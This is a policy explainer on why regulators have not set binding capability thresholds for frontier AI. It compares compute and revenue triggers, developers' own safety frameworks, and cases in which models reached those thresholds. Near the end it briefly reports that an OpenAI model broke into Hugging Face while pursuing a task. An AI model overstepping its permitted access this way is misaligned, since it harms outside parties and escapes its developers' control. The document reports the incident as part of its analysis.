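# Binding capability thresholds for frontier AI developers: why no regulator sets them and what a law would have to specify

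## What a binding capability threshold is

Policy researchers use the term "capability threshold" for a level of capability at which a developer must secure a model, restrict access to it or hold it back. A threshold might be, for example, the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. A few developers have written such thresholds into their own safety policies since 2023, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung wrote in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators "have yet to make use of capability thresholds". Since then, the European Union's AI Act has come into force and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI. These laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable models, but none appears to set a capability threshold with legal force. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by late November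 2026, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 2023 British government definition referred to "today's most advanced models" and that the 2024 version dropped "today's", so the frontier advances as models improve. There is little agreement beyond that core definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute, along with the view that the term is hype.

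The meaning of "frontier" changes over time, which makes the term awkward for a court to apply, so legislators have defined it by the amount of computation used in training. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run), while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though each law defines the group differently.

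A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do some specific harmful thing, or help a person do it. Testers may give the model a fixed set of problems, probe it with hostile prompts, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model. For cyber attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on a practice range where an AI agent must work through a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The paper treats the range as the best public stand-in for the ability that developers' cyber thresholds describe, but cautions that success on it does not directly estimate success at real crime.

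Developers commonly run a first evaluation before they add safeguards and then analyse the risk that remains, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The order matters because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards are the response to crossing it.

The main developers track three domains: cyberattacks, biological weapons (often grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons) and automated AI research. In the weapons and cyber domains, a person uses the model to cause harm, so testers can assess how much it helps an attacker. Automated AI research, where models do the work of the people who build models, has no single route to harm. Anterola and colleagues include it because it could worsen other dangers, including the loss of human control over AI systems.

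### Four conditions

A rule is a binding capability threshold if it meets all of the following conditions.

1. A public authority sets the line. This can be a legislature, or an agency acting under powers that a legislature has given it.
2. The line is a stated level of what a particular model can do. Whether a model has crossed it depends on the abilities of that model, and not on how the developer built it or what somebody later does with it.
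3. Crossing the line triggers a stated duty to secure the model, restrict it or withhold it.
4. The duty is enforceable, so that a developer that ignores it faces a fine, a court order or some other legal consequence.

The literature uses the term more loosely. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a capability threshold as a combination of model capabilities and adequate safeguards, but warns that other people use the term for the capabilities alone. That narrower usage suits a legal rule better because it separates the trigger from what the developer must do in response. The survey reserves "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A red line in law would also meet the four conditions, and the developer's duty would be to stop.

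The 166 experts who took part in that survey in autumn 2024 wanted something close to this. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average agreement was 1.56 that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and 1.46 that governments should be able to enforce them. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Respondents also leaned against governments setting them alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that also include companies, academics and affected people (1.08). The condition about public authority leaves room for such panels, because a regulator can take advice from anyone as long as the developer does not get to choose its own threshold. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so it is better evidence on their design than on the demand for them.

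Suppose a law requires a national testing institute to run each new frontier model against a sealed copy of a corporate network before any release, with the model's trained refusals removed and no human helping it. If the model takes control of the network in at least three of ten attempts, the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a named security standard, and may offer the model only to vetted security firms. If the developer releases the model more widely, it owes five per cent of its yearly turnover, and a court can order it to withdraw the model.

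The numbers are made up, and three in ten might be a poor threshold. But the legislature has chosen a definite threshold, each model is tested to see whether it exceeds it, and exceeding it triggers a specific duty that carries a penalty.

### Rules that resemble it

Most of the rules that people mistake for a capability threshold differ from this imagined statute in one respect.

A compute threshold would count the arithmetic operations used in training instead of running the network test. It can satisfy every condition except the one about capability, since a count of operations describes how a developer made the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is attractive for its timing and certainty, because a developer can estimate it before training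 begins, whereas nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but argue against using it to decide whether a risky release may go ahead.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself, and older industries already have them. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues, who collect these figures, suggest that an AI version might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of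 economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.

Such a rule also fails the capability condition, because whether a model exceeds the limit depends not only on the model but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. An unchanged model could be under the limit one year and over it the next.

Capability thresholds have the opposite weakness. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that they mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the threat landscape, which makes the safeguards attached to them harder to justify. The criticism is fair, because a legislature that adopted a capability threshold would sometimes restrict models that nobody was in a position to abuse. The argument for accepting this drawback is that testers can measure what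 a model does, if imperfectly, while Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of AI risk to be "still highly unreliable".

A legal definition of harm can contain large round numbers without setting a capability threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as the chance that a frontier model plays a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or in causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers can learn from this definition which disasters to plan for, but not what level of capability is too much. The definition alone also doesn't require them to lock down a model.

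A legislature could attach a power to a definition of this sort. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic, one of the leading developers. The bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on a similar scale. That would supply the duty and the enforcement, but the trigger would still be a forecast of harm rather than a result the model had reached.

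Bans on a use are the easiest rules to distinguish from capability thresholds. The EU prohibits social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, among other practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These rules are public and enforceable, but they apply to conduct. A company breaks the ban on social scoring if it runs such a scheme, even on a weak model, but not if it merely has a powerful model that could run one.

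Some rules are hard to classify because they use dangerous capabilities to define which models they cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order required companies to report to the government, but not to restrict or withhold anything. Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria, a compute threshold determined which companies had to report.

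The EU's AI Act comes closer still. It requires developers of models with "high impact capabilities" to reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act meets all four conditions only on a generous reading of "stated level". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that, apart from a presumption based on compute, officials can weigh benchmark results together with the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and the number of users. They are therefore judging a model's general standing, and the Act doesn't specify what level of skill at, say, virology would require a particular safeguard.

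*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general tests.

### Requiring a threshold and setting one

The last rule that resembles a binding capability threshold is a duty on developers to publish thresholds of their own. It does not qualify because no public authority sets them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, a large developer must publish a framework that sets out how it tests for catastrophic risk and protects against it. The law does not specify the standards or methods, but it requires the developer to follow the ones it publishes. The developer may change its framework later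 if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days.

A law can require thresholds without specifying what they are. In California, a company's own promises acquire legal force, so the arrangement is not voluntary, but the state has not decided what level of capability is too high.

Suppose two developers' models each break into the test network in four of ten attempts. One developer's framework requires a lockdown at three successes, the other's at eight. If the law only requires frameworks, the first developer must lock its model down, the second may release its model, and both comply. Under the invented statute, both must lock down. The framework-only law also puts the more cautious developer at a disadvantage, which it can lawfully avoid by revising its framework. Anterola and colleagues expect that when one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, others will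 face pressure to match it. They also note that companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Better checking of compliance would not close the gap. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Illinois will have annual independent audits from 2028, but these presumably measure a developer against the framework it wrote, so a developer could pass every audit with its threshold in the wrong place. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York's new research centre will help review the frameworks that companies submit, but review would amount to setting thresholds only if it came with the power to reject a company's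 threshold and impose another.

International commitments show the same division. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to "set out thresholds" beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, leaving each company to choose its own. Governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds. By January 2026, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody had published an authoritative and generally accepted set.

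A binding threshold can still leave some decisions to developers. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured the same way for every company, that any company could exceed with stricter rules of its own. This minimum is still a research proposal. Auditors could use it today to compare companies, but it would bind companies only if an oversight body had the power to audit them and impose consequences.

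The US federal government has the reverse of California's arrangement. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for models' cyber capabilities. A public authority therefore sets a capability threshold, but participation is voluntary, so the arrangement fails the enforceability condition. Australia may or may not adopt a binding capability threshold. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory duties for frontier AI companies, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft legislation, nor even thresholds for which companies or models the regime would cover.

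## Training compute and revenue as legal triggers

Legislators have used training compute and, in three US states, the developer's revenue as substitutes for capability.

### The triggers in each jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²³ FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text (indicative only) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data |
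| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (a presumption of systemic risk) | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| California | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | A published frontier AI framework, which the developer must follow |
| New York | As in California | Broadly as in California |
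| Illinois | As in California | Broadly as in California, plus independent audits from 2028 |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus ministry criteria | Risk assessment and reduction, a system for handling safety incidents |
| United Kingdom | None | Testing by agreement with developers |
| China | No compute trigger; public services that could sway opinion | Security assessment, filing of the algorithm |
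| Japan | None | A general duty to cooperate, without penalties |

The California, New York and Illinois laws now share a definition. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, explains that New York's law originally also required a training cost of at least $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois adopted the same language.

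A developer can rebut the European presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and lets the science ministry add further criteria. A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of that size.

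Britain has no frontier AI statute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that the government had promised a bill for that year, but the government's AI update of September 2026 listed none. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply according to a service's public reach, so a provider whose service could shape opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, regardless of how much compute it used. A comprehensive Chinese AI law has circulated in draft since 2023, according to Caputo. Japan's 2025 AI promotion law mostly sets up government planning and contains no penalties. None of these countries appears to set a legal threshold based on capability.

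The American figure began as the stopgap threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes, the order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A separate trigger covered data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

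In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a second federal rule, the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The new administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The state laws still use the 10²⁶ figure from an order that is no longer in force, but they leave out the order's lower threshold for biological models.

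### How to count the operations

A legal compute threshold is only as good as the method for counting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out two methods. The first works from the design of the model. For a large language model of the standard kind, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six is approximately the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go toward making a prediction, and about four go toward working out how the parameter should change.

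Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures that Meta published in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The same model would have crossed the European threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens, but would have needed about 41 trillion to cross the American one.

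The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. Many newer models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these a developer would count the active ones or turn to the second method, which works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the developer achieves. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a cluster of 20,000 of these chips would reach the European threshold in 12 days and the American threshold in just under four months.

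Training compute is easy to calculate once someone has decided what to include. The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The total excludes compute used for evaluations and for failed experiments whose results the developer discards. A distilled model's total also excludes the compute used to train its parent model.

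Estimates may also be off by 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. This hardly matters for a model far from the threshold, but a developer whose model is just below it has some room to choose what figure to report.

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute became the standard trigger because, for several years, it predicted capability fairly well. Researchers found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers add compute and data. According to Caputo, this helped regulators roughly forecast what a training run would produce and concentrate on the few companies that could afford one.

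The practical case for compute thresholds rests on timing and ease of measurement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed an earlier bill, compares thresholds by when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. The European Commission expects developers to estimate compute before the main training run begins and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. An evaluation result would come too late to trigger some duties, such as one on how the developer handles its training data.

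Training compute is harder for a regulator to verify than is often assumed. A cloud company that hosts a training run could confirm the figure, but a regulator without access to the data centre must rely mostly on the developer's word. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an outside tester may be able to reproduce an evaluation result, which is harder to do with a compute total. They also cite an earlier New York AI law that let regulated companies decide whether it applied to them, and few concluded that it did.

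The report generally advises choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the law. One of its comparisons is the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by testing the product itself. For a law meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, the equivalent would be a threshold based on evaluation results. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach promising, but their main reservation is about which evaluations can be trusted.

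### Why compute tracks danger poorly

Training compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after training. Since 2024, developers have got better results by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses compute at run time. A model can solve a problem in an hour that it fails to solve in ten seconds, but its legal status is the same in both cases. The European total includes the training that teaches a model to reason but not the reasoning itself, and Caputo doubts that the Act's phrase about cumulative training compute can be read to cover it.

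Caputo went further and suggested in January 2025 that gains from larger training runs might be coming to an end. That forecast needs some caution, because companies had not given up on scale. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP only a month later. But the objection to the legal trigger doesn't depend on the forecast, because developers have a second way to make a model more capable.

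Distillation opens a wider gap. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model above as a teacher and trains a 30-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the student takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold. Having the teacher write a trillion tokens of private training text would add less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The student may inherit much of the teacher's capability, but the total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The European Commission treats later work by the same developer as part of one model's lifecycle, which might bring some distilled versions back into scope, but a student trained by a different company would be harder to cover.

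As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubled each year, a developer could use about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP four years earlier. This rate is illustrative, but any steady improvement would eventually let equally capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold.

Newer models do not always use more training compute than the ones they replace. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. A rule that ranks models by training compute would place GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is more capable.

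Specialised models are also hard to cover with a compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, so one threshold cannot suit them all. The 2023 executive order tried to address this by setting a lower threshold for biological data. The European rules apply to general-purpose models, so a model that can do only a narrow set of scientific tasks would normally fall outside them, however much compute it used.

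All of these problems let capable models go unregulated. A compute trigger also wrongly covers more models over time, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary products cross a threshold that once marked the frontier. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

### How many models pass each line

When the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP first appeared in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and only a handful were believed to have passed 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI counts cited in Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), written for the think tank Third Way. Maldonado cites an Epoch projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027.

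The projections for 2030 are 357 models above the European line and 239 above the American one. If they are right, the two regimes will differ much less, since two-thirds of the models that Europe presumes risky would also be frontier models in California. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the projections date from 2025 and developers often keep their compute figures private, but it is hard to doubt that the counts will rise. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an April 2026 report for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models would probably pass the European line within months.

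A trigger that covers hundreds of models may still be a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but it no longer singles out the most dangerous ones. If a legislature attached a lockdown or a ban on release to that trigger, it would restrict far too many models.

### What the revenue test adds

The $500 million revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier state duties. US banks similarly face closer supervision at $250 billion in assets, but a bank's assets are much more directly related to the damage its failure would do than an AI company's revenue is to the danger of its models.

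Bommasani and colleagues had advised against customary measures of company size. They argued that small firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. A size test alone would also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California avoided this second problem by requiring that a company also meet the compute test, so a supermarket chain with a chatbot is not covered.

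A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and owe only the lighter duties, while an established company with a weaker model just over that threshold would owe the full set. There is a fair argument for sparing new firms the cost of compliance, but a firm's ability to pay has no bearing on whether its model could help somebody build a weapon.

### A first filter and attempts at repair

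Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms and defend the thresholds only as a first filter, the role Koessler and colleagues recommend. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that legislators should not rely on training compute alone.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches too many models. If the next stage is a test, harmless models pass it, and including them does little harm. It is a poor answer to distillation and better algorithms, which can keep a capable model below the threshold so that it never reaches the next stage. It also assumes that there is a next stage. In the three states, that stage is the developer's own framework, so the government never replaces the rough proxy with a measurement.

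Legislators have tried to cover capable models trained with less compute. The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024. The second test would have covered an efficient model with a small training run. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped this test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which could only narrow the bill's reach. Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. New York also removed a provision for capable models with low compute in 2026, when it dropped its coverage of distilled models.

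The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced on the Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and be supplemented with capability benchmarks. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to relieve local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

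Progress since then has been slow. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a new figure. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps the threshold at 10²⁵. Raising it would bring fewer harmless models into the category, but would also leave out more distilled and efficient models.

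Maldonado and Sexton both want the United States to move towards a definition based on capability. Maldonado would have Congress direct CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to write one in consultation with industry and keep it current. Such a definition would address most of the objections to using compute as a trigger, but only if it named particular dangerous skills.

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not read this as a fixed level. A model that can guide a novice through producing a virus could therefore leave the category once its rivals had moved far enough ahead, even if its own capabilities had not changed.

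## The thresholds developers set for themselves

Laws that rely on compute and revenue leave developers to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Most leading developers have done this in published frameworks, which describe levels of capability and the safeguards a model needs at each level. These thresholds aren't binding, but they are the best evidence so far of how capability thresholds work in practice.

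### From the first policy to the Seoul commitments

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of developers setting their own capability thresholds, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds and to publish how they would evaluate their models for severe risks. Four more companies signed later.

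Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, while those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only nine gave conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

Seven companies promised to test for a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI had thresholds but made no such promise. This omission is serious because a developer that tests half-heartedly can conclude that almost any model is below its threshold. METR counted whether each element was present, which is an easy standard to meet, and noted that the policies differ substantially in approach.

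Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must now supply a framework, as the largest developers must in California.

### How a framework works

The clearest example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

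OpenAI describes two levels in each area. "High" means the model significantly increases an existing danger, while "Critical" means it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

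The next step is to test the model, usually in several ways. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, for example, it ran uplift trials with novices, measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions. Somebody then has to judge whether the results amount to "meaningful" help.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and management decides. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it during development and have safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, those safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

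Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

Anthropic used to work much as OpenAI does, with fixed safeguards for each level, but it has loosened the connection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four thresholds:

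- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating research in fields such as AI itself

For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse them. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to share policy recommendations with governments.

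Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that argues for its conclusions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If the argument relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

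### Different lines for the same model

The companies' cyber thresholds show how much the definitions vary. The table condenses the wording of the texts that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company and level | What the model must do | Compared with | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not stated | Safeguards before release, security controls during development |
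| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI | Security and deployment safeguards |
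| Anthropic, since version 3.0 | No formal threshold | None | No safeguards tied to a cyber level |

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm. However, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional damage would result, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

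Suppose a model can break into ordinary business networks by itself, but only through weaknesses that criminals' existing tools already exploit well. OpenAI would probably rate it High, because the model automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model than without any generative AI. If criminals are held back by the difficulty of collecting ransoms rather than of breaking in, the additional damage might be small and the model would stay below the threshold. Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply.

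In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a worrying level of cyber capability but said the exact threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0 without settling the question, though it still runs cyber evaluations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework includes tiers of cyber risk, but the tiers are not explicitly linked to thresholds.

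The companies also choose different baselines. For biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes a threshold harder to reach because people could already do more with the tools available by then.

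A few smaller developers have been more precise. Magic, a company that builds coding models, sets one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. That would be difficult to measure, but an outsider could at least tell what Magic was trying to measure.

### What happened when models reached a line

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in 2026. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company tightened security before it knew whether Astra had reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption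 of the model's weights among the measures. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security standard.

After further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

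OpenAI still released Astra after it reached the highest level in the framework. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later, under the name GPT-6 Astra. In November the company released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. It rated this model Critical too, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

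OpenAI followed its framework, which requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model but doesn't ban releasing one. But OpenAI also decided what counted as adequate. Under a binding threshold, a regulator would decide this or the law would define it, though the result might have been the same.

The Critical level seems to have affected OpenAI's behaviour. By 18 August the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the additional computing needed for new monitoring at about 20%. But the threshold was not the only cause of these changes. In July a different OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task, and OpenAI described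 the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards.

More recently, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company needed more time to meet its safety standards, which now include stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. The framework has no level above Critical, so a capability rating alone could not have distinguished the released model from the withheld one.

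Anthropic's decision about biological weapons was less clear-cut. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a safety report published in June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the level for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the level for new ones. It also acknowledged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

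These findings are compatible because of how Anthropic defines CB-2. The model must be able to replace one of a few world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and use a new weapon without recruiting one. A model that makes such a team much more effective doesn't meet the definition if the team still needs the specialist. Telling these cases apart takes expert judgment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. Because of the CB-1 finding, Anthropic is keeping its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the weights.

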